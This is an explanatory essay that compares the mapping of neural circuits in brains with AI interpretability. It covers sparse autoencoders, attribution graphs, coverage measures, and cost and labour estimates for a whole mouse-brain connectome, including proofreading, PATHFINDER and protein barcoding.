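# Can the mapping of neural networks keep pace with their growth? Mouse connectomics and AI interpretability compared

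## What is mapped in a brain and in a language model, and what keeping pace means

Connectomics is the branch of neuroscience that maps how nerve cells connect. It produces connectomes, which are maps of all the neurons in a piece of nervous tissue and the synapses, or contact points, between them. Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies the computations inside neural networks, now mostly the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers look for features, which are directions or patterns in a model's internal activity that represent something a person can often name. They also try to work out how features activate one another and produce the model's output.

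Both fields began with manual work on small objects. John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues traced the roughly 300 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* by hand and published the result in 1986 (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, 2025). Some thirty years later, researchers inspected individual neurons of artificial networks and found ones that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Neither approach works for the systems that people now want to map. A mouse brain has some 63 to 70 million neurons, though that number stays the same while mapping methods improve. The developer of a frontier language model (one of the most advanced at a given time) may replace it within weeks.

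### From tissue to connectome

Making a connectome destroys the brain. Technicians pump chemicals through the tissue to preserve its structure, then remove the brain and stain it, usually with osmium or another heavy metal, so that cell membranes show up under an electron microscope. *The Mind of a Mouse* (Abbott, Bock and colleagues, 2020) lists obstacles to a complete mouse connectome, including staining nearly a cubic centimetre of tissue evenly and cutting it without losing any.

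The slices have to be very thin, typically 30 to 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Some laboratories instead shave layers off the block with an ion beam or a diamond knife and image each fresh surface. This fine detail is necessary because the thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's signals away, are about 50 nanometres across, and because recognising synapses requires image points 10 to 20 nanometres wide. Imaging at that resolution is slow. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty electron microscopes with 91 beams each would need about four years of uninterrupted scanning to image 500 cubic millimetres, slightly more than one mouse brain.

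Software then aligns the images and assigns each point in them to a particular cell, a step called segmentation. Segmentation errors either split one neuron into pieces or merge different neurons into one. Even rare errors cause problems, because an axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 images if each image covers 20 nanometres of depth.

Proofreading is the correction of these splits and merges, mostly by people. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that it takes about 40 hours to proofread the local part of the axon of one pyramidal cell, a large type of neuron, in mouse cortex. At 2,000 working hours a year, one proofreader would do this for 50 cells a year. The estimate comes from a personal communication and concerns one of the hardest kinds of cell, so it is a poor average for a whole brain. Still, they consider proofreading the biggest use of time and money in electron-microscope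 connectomics.

In the last step, annotation, researchers attach cell types and other information to the corrected shapes. Abbott and colleagues expected a mouse connectome to supply at least a census of anatomical cell types, the partners of every neuron, and measurements of each synapse, such as its size. But electron microscopy reveals few molecules, so researchers mostly can't tell, for example, which receptors a synapse has. The map also shows one animal at one moment, and living synapses can change within minutes.

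### From text to features

The weights of a language model, the numbers that set how strongly one unit acts on another, are stored in a file. Anyone who has the file can read every weight and run the model as often as they like. They therefore have the equivalent of a brain's wiring diagram without any microscopy.

A biological neuron is a physical cell that researchers can count and trace, whatever its function. The units of a language model are just as easy to count, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a single unit that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Even a complete list of units would be nearly useless, so researchers have to infer the model's natural parts.

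The usual explanation for this is superposition, which Elhage and collaborators at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, worked out in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A network can store more features than it has units if each feature has its own direction in the space of activity and the directions overlap a little. The overlap causes interference only when several features are active together, which seldom happens if features are sparse (few active at once). Barez and colleagues caution that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic units can arise even in a network with enough units for every feature, and dictionaries can yield interpretable features where there is no superposition.

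To start mapping a language model, researchers run a large body of ordinary text through it and store the activity at a chosen site for each token (a word or piece of a word). One common site is the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results. Another is the output of an MLP block, the part of a layer that transforms each token position separately. At either site, the stored activity for each token is a list of d numbers, h.

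On these lists they train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites the activity as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. Training such networks goes by the name of dictionary learning. In its standard form an SAE has an encoder, which computes the sparse code z, a decoder, which rebuilds the activity as ĥ, and a loss L for training to reduce:

z = ReLU(E h + c)

ĥ = D z + b

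L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|), averaged over the stored activity

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. E and D are tables of learned numbers, and c and b are learned offsets. The code z has m entries, most of them zero, and m is larger than d, often four to eight times as large in a model's middle layers. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, so D is the dictionary. In the loss, the squared term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, the other term penalizes every active feature, and λ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

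A toy case shows the arithmetic. Take a model with two units and three features, for city names, dates and program code, whose directions are three arrows of length one at equal angles:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The first unit responds to all three features, so its value alone doesn't determine which features are active. Suppose the rows of E and the columns of D are these arrows, and the offsets are zero. When only the city feature is active, at strength 2, h is (2, 0). The encoder computes 2, −1 and −1, ReLU turns these into z = (2, 0, 0), and the decoder returns exactly (2, 0). When the city and date features are both active at strength 2, h is (1, √3). The code is then (1, 1, 0), which has the right features active but at half their strength, and the decoder returns (½, √3/2), a squared error of 1. With λ at 0.1, the loss is 0.2 in the first case and 1.2 in the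 second.

Even in the easy case, the sparsity term pushes the code below its true value. A code of 1.95 would give a loss of 0.1975, slightly lower than the 0.2 for the true code of 2. Barez and colleagues describe this shrinkage as a main reason for the many variants of the SAE. One popular variant, Top-k, drops the sparsity term and keeps only the k largest entries of the code, with k commonly between 32 and 150.

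A trained dictionary is a list of unlabelled directions, or features. To label a feature, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. One example given with *Gemma Scope*, Google DeepMind's set of dictionaries for its Gemma models, is a feature for words related to cats, which the phrase "I like cats" activates. Large dictionaries have too many features to label by hand, so researchers use automated labelling, in which a language model describes each feature and a scoring step checks the description, for instance by testing whether it predicts the feature's activity on new text.

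A dictionary can reconstruct well without accurately mapping the model's real parts, according to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026). Training rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction, which does not guarantee that the dictionary recovers the true features, and researchers can check recovery directly only on artificial data. In one such test, with 128 known features, the recovery rate of a Top-k SAE fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when k rose from 20 to 50. The survey also reports that, in several settings, SAEs trained on networks with randomised weights, which have learned nothing, had average interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs trained on trained networks. Barez and colleagues estimate that 10 to 50% of the entries in a poorly tuned dictionary are dead features, which almost never activate.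 The number of entries in a dictionary is therefore at best an upper limit on what it has mapped.

### From features to circuits

An SAE describes activity at one place in the model, but not how that activity came about. The MLP blocks make this hard to reconstruct because their output is not a simple weighted sum of their input. A transcoder learns to produce a block's output from its input, again through a few active features, so a person can inspect the steps in between. A cross-layer transcoder does this for several layers at once, using features it reads at one layer to help rebuild the outputs of later layers as well. It takes much more compute to train.

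With these replacements in place, researchers can do circuit tracing. They run a single prompt, note which features are active, and calculate how much each contributed to later features and to the token the model produced. The diagram of those features and influences is called an attribution graph.

An attribution graph and a connectome look similar when drawn, but they differ greatly in scope. The connectome contains every synapse in the tissue, regardless of what the animal is doing. The graph applies to one prompt and, with most current methods, one output token. Barez and colleagues describe behaviour that unfolds over many tokens as still hard to trace. The nearest biological equivalent to the graph would be a wiring diagram overlaid with a recording of neural activity during one act.

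Unlike with fixed tissue, researchers can test the graph of a language model by switching a feature off, or strengthening it, and seeing whether the output changes as the graph predicts. But a successful intervention can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss an experiment by Makelov and co-workers in which an edit changed the model's answer by activating a pathway that had been dormant. The result seemed to confirm a mechanism that was not the one the model normally used.

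### Coverage and pace

Coverage is the share of a system that a map accounts for:

C = M / S

Coverage, C, is M/S, where M is the amount mapped and S is the size of the system in the same unit. If M grows by a factor of a each year and S by a factor of b, coverage is multiplied by a/b each year. As an invented example, suppose mappers have covered 100 parts of a 1,000-part system, so that C is 10%, and that they triple M every year. If the system stays the same size, coverage reaches 30% after one year and 90% after two. If the system quadruples each year, coverage falls to 7.5% (300 of 4,000 parts) after one year and 5.6% (900 of 16,000) after two, even though the mapped amount still triples each year.

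The calculation assumes that M accumulates. It does in a single brain, because a proofread neuron stays proofread. When a developer replaces a model, M drops to the part of the old map that still fits the new model. Brains differ too, and Abbott and colleagues expect every mouse connectome to be unique, but they also expect the first to serve as a baseline for the rest.

Coverage also depends heavily on the unit used to measure it. Zanichelli and colleagues mention a cubic millimetre of human temporal cortex that researchers have imaged throughout, but people had fully proofread only 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells identified in it. Coverage is therefore complete by volume but about 0.65% by proofread cells. The toy SAE's coverage also varies with the unit. It found both active features, but its reconstruction accounted for only 75% of the activity (a squared error of 1 out of a squared length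 of 4).

For language models, S itself is uncertain. Parameters and layers are easy to count, but nobody knows how many features a large model has. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) suggests viewing a polysemantic model as a compressed version of a larger, hypothetical network with one neuron per concept. If that is right, S should be the size of that larger network, which no one has measured. Percentages for models therefore refer to things like the share of layers that have a dictionary or the share of activity reconstructed, and either may be high while many features remain unidentified.

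"Keeping pace" can mean three things. One is covering a larger system, so that C holds steady or rises as S grows, which requires a ≥ b.

Keeping pace can also mean finishing a map before the system is out of date. The map lag is the time between a model's release and the publication of a map of it. To keep pace in this sense, the lag must be shorter than the time between the model's release and its successor's. Connectomics has no such deadline, because fixed tissue can be stored for years.

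In the remaining sense, mapping keeps pace if its cost stays a constant share of the system's cost. For a model, the natural measure is mapping overhead, the compute spent on its dictionaries divided by the compute spent on training it. A brain has no training cost, so the closest substitute is the mapping cost per neuron, or the mapping project's whole budget.

A laboratory could keep pace in one of these senses but not in another. If it always used 5% of training compute on dictionaries, its overhead would be constant. But if the dictionaries took six months to produce and the laboratory had a new model every three months, each map would describe a model that had already been replaced by the time the map was finished.

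Comparing actual projects on these terms takes five entries for each.

| Entry | Brain | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Neurons, synapses or volume of tissue | Parameters, layers and dictionary entries |
| Machine cost | Microscope time, storage, computing for alignment and segmentation | Compute for running text, training dictionaries and labelling |
| Human hours | Proofreading and annotation | Checking labels and reading attribution graphs |
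| Time | From preparing the tissue to releasing the map | Duration of the work, and the map lag |
| What is missing | Uncorrected cells, molecules, change over time | Reconstruction error, dead or unlabelled features, untraced prompts |

Few projects publish all five. Zanichelli and colleagues think it is not yet feasible to draw a precise historical trend line for neuron reconstruction, because methods differ in compute, image quality and target. They ask the field to start reporting standard figures, such as hours of human labour per cubic micrometre.

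## The whole mouse brain: the 2023 projection and the finished maps behind it

Nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain, so every estimate of its cost is extrapolated from smaller maps. The oldest of these is the worm's. *Whole-brain imaging reaches new heights (and lengths)* describes how White's group cut slices 50 nanometres thick and aligned thousands of printed pictures by hand. Zanichelli and colleagues add that the diagram combined material from eight worms. According to Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains*, mapping the 302 neurons took over ten years, or at most about 30 neurons a year.

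### From the worm to the fruit fly

The connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain followed in 2024. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* describes how the FlyWire team realigned images that were already public, segmented every neuron automatically and built an online system for people to correct the results. The finished map has 139,255 neurons and about 130 million synapses, according to Jekely Lab's lecture slides, *Large-volume EM and connectomics*.

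Proofreading the fly connectome took 33 person-years, according to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024). That is 66,000 hours, or about 28 minutes per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues cite 11.2 hours per neuron for early reconstructions traced entirely by hand. At that rate, the fly connectome would have taken about 780 person-years, so automatic segmentation saved about 96% of the labour.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* credits tens of thousands of volunteers with proofreading the fly connectome. According to the FlyWire team, however, fly laboratories did much of the early work, mostly on neurons they wanted to study anyway. Central teams at Princeton and Cambridge then corrected most of the rest, with contributions from citizen scientists. The fly project is therefore weak evidence that a mouse project could rely on volunteers.

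In September 2026 an international group published the connectome of a male fly, this time including the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, written by two of the partners in the work, describes it as the largest brain map to date. It contains 166,700 neurons and 124 million synaptic connections. According to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, an announcement by one of the British public funders, the team cut the nervous system, which is the size of a poppy seed, into 66 pieces and imaged each one by shaving off layers. The imaging took seven electron microscopes a year.

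These dates and counts give a doubling time for the number of neurons in the largest finished connectome:

doubling time = years elapsed / log₂(later count / earlier count)

The neuron count of finished maps grew 461-fold from the worm to the female fly. That is 8.85 doublings in 38 years, or one every 4.3 years. Ending the series with the male fly instead gives one every 4.4 years. A mouse brain of 70 million neurons is 8.7 doublings beyond the male fly, so at the same pace researchers would finish mapping it around 2064.

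That date is not very reliable because it comes from a line through two points, and progress between them was very uneven. The fly larva connectome, finished in 2023, has 3,016 neurons, only ten times as many as the worm's. The adult female fly connectome came a year later and was 46 times as large as the larva's, although other researchers had mapped about half of a fly's brain by 2020. Progress came in jumps, when imaging and segmentation software became good enough to map the next animal.

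Cost per neuron fell over the same period. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it was $16,500 for the original worm connectome and roughly $100 for recent larval zebrafish projects, in 2025 prices and including everything from tissue preparation to proofreading. By these estimates, the cost fell 165-fold, halving about every five years.

The two figures are for worm and larval zebrafish neurons, though, not mouse neurons, and the zebrafish brains have been segmented but are still being proofread. The worm's 302 neurons cost about $5 million at $16,500 each, while a mouse brain would cost $7 billion even at $100 per neuron. There are good reasons to expect a mouse neuron to cost more than a larval zebrafish's.

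### A cubic millimetre of cortex

The best evidence on mouse neurons comes from MICrONS, a consortium set up in 2016 under IARPA, the US intelligence services' research agency. Its members imaged and segmented a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, and published the result in 2025. The images take up over a petabyte (a million gigabytes). The volume contains roughly 120,000 neurons, nearly as many as the female fly's brain, and software detected 523 million synapses in it, four times the fly's number.

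By January 2025, people had proofread a little over 1,700 axons in this volume, or about 1.4% of its neurons. If each took the 40 hours estimated for a pyramidal cell, the total was 68,000 hours, or 34 person-years. Correcting these axons may therefore have taken as much work as correcting an entire fly brain. The real total could well be lower, since pyramidal cells are unusually hard. Still, researchers who have worked on both animals told Zanichelli and colleagues that mammalian neurons, which are larger and more complicated in shape, are much harder to proofread.

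Another measurement comes from Motta and co-workers, who in 2019 published a map of a 90 by 90 by 60 micrometre block of mouse somatosensory cortex, the region that handles touch. The work took 4,000 person-hours, most of it spent on places where the software had split or merged axons. Zanichelli and colleagues present this as quick, which it was for the time, but the block is only about one two-thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At the same rate, a full cubic millimetre would take more than 4,000 person-years.

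Researchers have proofread about 0.65% of the cells in the human cortex sample, less than half the share in MICrONS. No one has completed a map of either sample, so the cost of doing so is unknown.

### The Wellcome projection

In 2023 Wellcome, a British charitable foundation that funds health research, published *Scaling up connectomics*, a plan that aims to map a whole mouse brain with electron microscopes in 10 to 15 years, or between 2033 and 2038. To get from the male fly connectome to a whole mouse brain by then, researchers would have to double the number of neurons in the largest connectome every 10 to 17 months. In the past, that number doubled about every four years. Zimmer (2025), reporting on MICrONS for *The New York Times*, wrote that mapping a full mouse brain would take decades or centuries with current methods, and that the scientists will need additional tricks to do it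 in one decade.

Wellcome expects only a handful of centres in the world to do the imaging, with the later software stages spread more widely. It also recommends mapping many smaller pieces of mouse brain in which researchers have recorded neural activity or labelled molecules. The cost of mapping these pieces would be in addition to that of the single reference connectome.

*A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) breaks down the cost in a chart adapted from the Wellcome report. Payne writes for E11 Bio, a non-profit developing protein barcodes to replace most proofreading, so he has an interest in showing that proofreading is expensive.

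| Step | Cost and duration | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $300 million over 5 years | $0.3 billion |
| Alignment and segmentation | $400 million a year for 2 years | $0.8 billion |
| Proofreading | $2 billion a year for 7 to 15 years | $7 to 21 billion as stated, $14 to 30 billion by multiplication |
| Cloud storage of raw images (from Payne's text) | | over $1 billion |

**Imaging.** The four-year estimate by Zanichelli and colleagues is easy to rework. A cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ cubes measuring 10 nanometres on each side. Each cube is one voxel, the three-dimensional version of a pixel. For twenty microscopes that each record 200 million voxels a second:

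500 mm³ × 10¹⁵ voxels per mm³ = 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels

20 × 2 × 10⁸ voxels per second = 4 × 10⁹ voxels per second

5 × 10¹⁷ / (4 × 10⁹) = 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds, or 4.0 years

The weak point of the calculation is its assumed imaging speed. A 91-beam microscope can reach 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts, but Zanichelli and colleagues put the effective rate at 100 to 200 million after allowing for downtime and sample changes. Their calculation uses 200 million. At 100 million, the same twenty microscopes would take eight years. Elsewhere they estimate that a five-year scan would need 40 to 50 microscopes, which implies only 60 to 80 million voxels a second from each.

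Voxel size matters even more, because the number of voxels falls with the cube of their side length. Doubling the side to 20 nanometres would cut the number of voxels eightfold and the scan to six months. But 20 nanometres is at the coarse end of the usable range, and poorer images tend to create more segmentation errors, so extra proofreading would use up some of the time saved on imaging.

The plan calls for twenty microscopes running for four years, or 80 microscope-years. That is only about eleven times the microscope time used for the male fly, for thousands of times as much tissue, so each machine would have to image hundreds of times more tissue a year than the fly team's machines did.

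Zanichelli and colleagues put the price of an advanced instrument at $0.5 million to $10 million, with about as much again for three to five years of maintenance. Twenty of the most expensive ones would cost $400 million including maintenance, close to the $300 million in Payne's chart. But they also give running costs of $1,000 to $5,000 an hour. Running twenty microscopes for four years comes to about 700,000 hours, which would cost between $0.7 billion and $3.5 billion. Imaging may therefore cost several times what the chart shows.

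**Segmentation and storage.** On the chart's figures, alignment and segmentation would cost $0.8 billion, more than twice as much as imaging. The cost of storage depends mainly on whether anyone needs to keep the raw images, which amount to an exabyte (1,000 petabytes) at two bytes per voxel. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a method that compresses such images up to 128-fold without harming later neuron reconstruction. At that maximum, an exabyte would shrink to about 8 petabytes, and a $1 billion storage bill would fall to about $8 million if the cost fell in proportion.

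According to Wellcome, manual proofreading would take more time and money than any other step with present technology. This was not yet the usual view a few years earlier, when Chen and Flint discussed the mouse proposal by Abbott and colleagues in *What connectomics can learn from genomics* (2021). They put its price at hundreds of millions of dollars and were impressed by the volume of data. That sum would pay for little more than the imaging cost in the chart. Payne, by contrast, writes that a single mouse connectome would cost more than the human genome project.

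### Conflicting figures for proofreading

Accounts of the Wellcome report differ on its projections for proofreading and cost. Wellcome's summary gives about 100,000 person-years of proofreading, while *NeuroAI for AI Safety* cites the report for 0.3 to 1 million. Asimov Press cites it for a total of $10 billion and about 15 years, and Zanichelli and colleagues cite it for proofreading costs of "upwards of $1 billion". Payne's chart is also inconsistent, since $2 billion a year for 7 to 15 years comes to $14 to 30 billion, not $7 to 21 billion.

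Payne's stated total of $7 to 21 billion is probably the right figure for proofreading. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* scales Wellcome's costs up by brain volume and estimates $20 to 59 trillion for a human brain. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain, according to *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024), so the equivalent estimate for the mouse is $8 to 25 billion. Payne's stated total plus his imaging and segmentation costs comes close to that, at $8 to 22 billion, and the $10 billion from Asimov Press also falls within this range. Calculating proofreading at $2 billion a year for 7 to 15 years would instead bring the overall cost to $15 to 31 billion, which fits much less well. The $2 billion may be the rate for the busiest years, since the stated total averages only $1 billion to $1.4 billion a year over the same period.

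Dividing $7 billion by 0.3 million person-years of labour gives about $23,000 per person-year, and dividing $21 billion by 1 million gives $21,000. Both are close to $20,000 a year, which is equivalent to the $10 an hour that Zanichelli and colleagues assume for outsourced proofreaders. A single wage fits both ends of the range, which suggests that the dollar and person-year figures come from the same calculation.

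Wellcome's 100,000 person-years would cost only $2 billion at that wage. To reach $7 to 21 billion, each person-year would have to cost $70,000 to $210,000, which is possible if trained staff in rich countries did the work. The 100,000 could also have originally been a number of workers, since 100,000 people at $20,000 each would cost $2 billion a year, exactly the annual figure in Payne's chart. This is a guess from the arithmetic, and it conflicts with Wellcome's wording, which plainly refers to person-years. The labour estimates still differ by a factor of three to ten.

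The quoted shares of the budget are also imprecise. Payne writes that proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the cost, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* puts it at over 97%. If imaging and segmentation cost $1.1 billion, proofreading at $7 to 21 billion would be 86 to 95% of the total. A 97% share would require about $36 billion of proofreading. On all these figures proofreading is by far the largest cost, and in most cases it would remain so even if imaging cost $3.5 billion.

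### Speed, wage and completeness

A proofreading budget is the product of four quantities:

cost = neurons × share proofread × hours per neuron × hourly wage

If all 70 million neurons are proofread, Wellcome's 100,000 person-years works out to 2.9 hours per neuron, and the range of 0.3 to 1 million person-years works out to 9 to 29 hours. Spending $1 billion at $10 an hour would buy only 1.4 hours per neuron. All of these figures lie between the 28 minutes measured for the fly and the 40 hours estimated for a mouse pyramidal cell, so the dispute is largely about how long the average mouse neuron would take to proofread.

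Simple scaling from completed work doesn't narrow this down much. The answer depends on which quantity one scales by:

| Work already done | Scaled up by | Person-years for a mouse brain |
|---|---|---|
| Female fly, 33 person-years | Number of neurons (500 times) | 17,000 |
| Female fly, 33 person-years | Number of synapses (2,000 times) | 66,000 |
| Female fly, 33 person-years | Volume of the whole brain (5,000 to 6,500 times) | 165,000 to 215,000 |
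| Female fly, 33 person-years | Mouse brain volume over fly neuropil volume (28,600 times) | 940,000 |
| Mouse pyramidal cell, 40 hours | Number of neurons (70 million) | 1.4 million |
| Motta's block of mouse cortex, 4,000 hours | Volume (1 million times) | 2.1 million |

The synapse row assumes that the whole mouse brain is as dense in synapses as the MICrONS sample. The two rows for fly volume differ because sources use different volumes for the fly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the mouse brain is about 5,000 times larger, and Payne about 6,500 times. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* gives a ratio of 28,571, based on a fly brain of 0.0175 cubic millimetres. But the FlyWire team give that figure as the volume of the fly's neuropil, the tissue of fibres and synapses without the surrounding cell bodies, so comparing it with the whole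 mouse brain inflates the ratio.

Scaling by neurons is almost certainly too optimistic, because segmentation errors occur along the length of a fibre and mouse neurons have far more fibre than fly neurons. The 940,000 figure is probably too pessimistic, partly because of the mismatched volumes and partly because synapses are denser in the fly. Fly neuropil has 7.4 synapses per cubic micrometre and mammalian cortex has fewer than one, so each cubic millimetre of mouse brain is likely to need less correction. The estimate from Motta's block is based on mouse tissue, but it assumes 2019 software and extrapolates from one small region of cortex.

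The 1.4 million figure has a different flaw. Most mouse neurons aren't in the cortex. The cerebellum has about 52 million neurons, and the neocortex about 8.6 million. If every neocortical neuron took 40 hours to proofread and every other neuron took as long as a fly neuron, the total would be about 187,000 person-years, nearly all of it for the neocortex. This estimate is crude because not every neocortical neuron is a pyramidal cell, and nobody has shown that the rest of the mouse brain is as easy to proofread as a fly's. Still, it is closer to Wellcome's 100,000 than to a million. Measured proofreading times for cerebellar neurons would improve the estimate more than another figure for pyramidal cells, because the cerebellum has six times as many neurons as the neocortex.

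All these speeds predate most of the newer automation. The AI proofreading system PATHFINDER and protein barcoding are both meant to cut the hours spent per neuron, and any large saving has to come from cutting those hours.

Hourly rates vary less than estimates of the hours needed. Zanichelli and colleagues use a rate of $10 an hour, so a neuron that takes 40 hours costs $400. But they report that a laboratory buying reconstruction as a service may pay $500 to $1,000 per neuron, or $12.50 to $25 an hour. At those higher rates, 100,000 person-years would cost $2.5 billion to $5 billion, and a million would cost $25 billion to $50 billion.

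Even at lower wages, a project would still have to find enough proofreaders. Finishing 100,000 person-years of work in ten years would take 10,000 full-time proofreaders, and finishing a million person-years would take 100,000. For comparison, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that at most 5,000 people in the world work on brain emulation and overlapping fields.

The remaining assumption concerns how complete the map has to be. The 40 hours for a pyramidal cell cover only the local part of its axon, but many axons run to distant regions. A strict connectome would need those long branches too, so the estimates are too low in this respect.

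For many purposes, however, a less complete map might do. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* examines this in a region of the fly's brain involved in navigation. More proofreading added synapses but did not necessarily change the relative strength of the connections between types of neuron by much. If about half the synapses from type A go to type B both before and after the last round of corrections, that round makes little difference to a study of cell types. The researchers compared only fairly advanced stages of proofreading, so their result does not show that raw segmentation is good enough. Someone who wants to know which individual neurons connect, for instance to look for the trace of a memory, also could not average out the errors across a type.

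A project that wanted to stop proofreading early would need to know when it had done enough, which is hard to judge without a perfect map to compare against. Martinez, Matelsky and colleagues (2026), in *Connectome quality converges predictably to reveal optimal stopping points during proofreading*, propose tracking simple measures of the whole network as corrections are made. They found that such measures converge predictably, so a team can estimate its progress from the partly corrected map alone. Stopping early would reduce the share proofread in the budget formula, and the cost of proofreading would fall in proportion. If a mouse project could stop after half of the work, a proofreading bill of $7 to 21 billion would fall to $3.5 to 10.5 billion, still more than imaging and segmentation together on the chart's figures.

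## Attempts to cut the cost of the mouse connectome

Three techniques could save more money than stopping proofreading early. Google's PATHFINDER software makes fewer mistakes when tracing neurons. Protein barcodes give each neuron a code that software can use to identify its scattered pieces. Expansion microscopy swells brain tissue enough for light microscopes to replace electron microscopes.

### Software that judges the shape of a neuron

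Ordinary segmentation left many errors in the MICrONS cubic millimetre, and people had made 1,046,656 edits to the volume by 16 September 2024, according to *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*. This work produced about 1,500 proofread cells (Park, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025, *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context*). That is roughly 700 edits per cell, or about three and a half minutes per edit if a cell takes 40 hours.

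The evidence for a proofreading edit can come from a very small area. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (2026), which tests AI models that take both images and text, shows them each possible mapping error in mouse tissue as four microscope views 2.5 micrometres across.

PATHFINDER also uses the larger shape. It segments the images into fragments, identifies ways to assemble them, and scores how plausible each resulting shape is. For instance, two fragments may look continuous where they touch, but joining them could produce an axon with a turn that real axons rarely make.

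For all the axons in a block of mouse cortex, *Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER*, by Januszewski, Templier and colleagues, reports an error rate about ten times lower than that of the previous best method and up to 84 times more proofreading throughput. The throughput figure comes from a comparison with earlier estimates for a whole mouse brain, not from timing two groups of proofreaders. A tenfold drop in errors would not obviously make people 84 times faster. Some of the gain may come from quicker handling of each error, and some from the earlier estimates being too pessimistic.

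The resulting speed is about 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour, according to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay of January 2026 by Max Schons, one of Zanichelli's co-authors. For a whole mouse brain:

500 mm³ = 5 × 10¹¹ µm³

5 × 10¹¹ / 67,200 = 7.4 million hours, or about 3,700 person-years

Without the 84-fold gain:

67,200 / 84 = 800 µm³ per hour

5 × 10¹¹ / 800 = 625 million hours, or about 310,000 person-years

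The slower figure is at the bottom of the range of 0.3 to 1 million person-years that some accounts take from the 2023 Wellcome report. PATHFINDER would reduce the work by a factor of 80 to 270 relative to that range, but only by a factor of 27 relative to the 100,000 person-years in Wellcome's own summary.

The figure of 67,200 is almost certainly the speed of people correcting the software's output, though Schons writes as if it were the speed of the software itself. A later Google project makes this clear. Januszewski and Rieger (2026), in *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, describe MoGen, a model that turns random clouds of points into realistic neuron shapes. They trained it on 1,795 mouse axons that people had already checked, and experts could not tell its fragments from real ones. When synthetic shapes made up 10% of PATHFINDER's training data, errors on axons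 held back for testing fell by 4.4%, mostly because of fewer false merges. They equate this reduction with 157 person-years of manual work on a whole mouse brain.

If 4.4% of the work is 157 person-years, all of it is about 3,600, close to the 3,700 above. The match is closer still at 2,080 hours a year (52 weeks of 40 hours), which makes 7.4 million hours 3,577 person-years, and 4.4% of that is 157. Google's researchers seem to have used the same speed in both places, so the match settles what the number means but doesn't independently confirm it.

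Proofreading 70 million neurons in 7.4 million hours would allow 6.4 minutes for each, less than a quarter of the 28 minutes that a fly neuron took. That is a lot to expect, even though most mouse neurons are in the cerebellum and may be easier to proofread than those in the cortex. Proofreading a whole cubic millimetre would be a good test. At 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour, it should take 7.4 person-years, so ten proofreaders could do it in nine months.

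Savings in practice have been smaller so far. *Autoproof* (2025) describes software that helped proofread the male fly connectome. In one kind of task, where people decide whether to join two fragments, it obtained 90% of the correct joins with 20% of the effort. The team also ran it on a million orphans, which are fragments that nobody had examined or attached to a neuron. It proposed 200,000 joins that were accurate enough to accept without checking, and these raised the completeness of the connections by 1.3 percentage points. Doing the same by hand would have taken about four person-years, a modest saving compared with the 33 person-years spent on the female fly. *Probe-EM* (2026), another tracing aid, cut manual proofreading time by a third.

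### Barcodes that identify a neuron

E11 Bio's method, PRISM, changes the tissue so that neurons are easier to tell apart. Researchers inject a mouse brain with a mixture of harmless viruses. Each virus carries the gene for one of 18 proteins, and each protein has a short tag that a matching antibody recognises. Several viruses enter each neuron at random, and the neuron makes their proteins, which spread through its branches. The combination of tags in a neuron is its barcode, and 18 tags allow 2¹⁸ − 1, or 262,143, combinations.

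After slicing the brain and expanding the slices fivefold, technicians stain them with a few antibodies, image them, wash the antibodies out and repeat the staining and imaging. The pilot study took seven rounds. Five of the 23 targets were synaptic proteins rather than barcode tags, so the images also contain some of the molecular information that electron microscopy lacks.

The software uses the barcodes in two steps. During segmentation, it compares neighbouring points and keeps them apart if their barcodes differ, which prevents false merges. It then averages the barcode over each fragment and joins nearby fragments that match, which repairs splits. *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first step let the software trace a neuron four times further before making an error, and that both steps together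 let it trace eight times further.

That eightfold gain is in comparison with images in a single fluorescent colour, not with electron microscopy, so it can't simply be multiplied by PATHFINDER's factor of 84. It also applies only to neurons that had taken up the tags. The test volume was ten million cubic micrometres, or one 50,000th of a mouse brain, and came from the hippocampus, a region important for memory.

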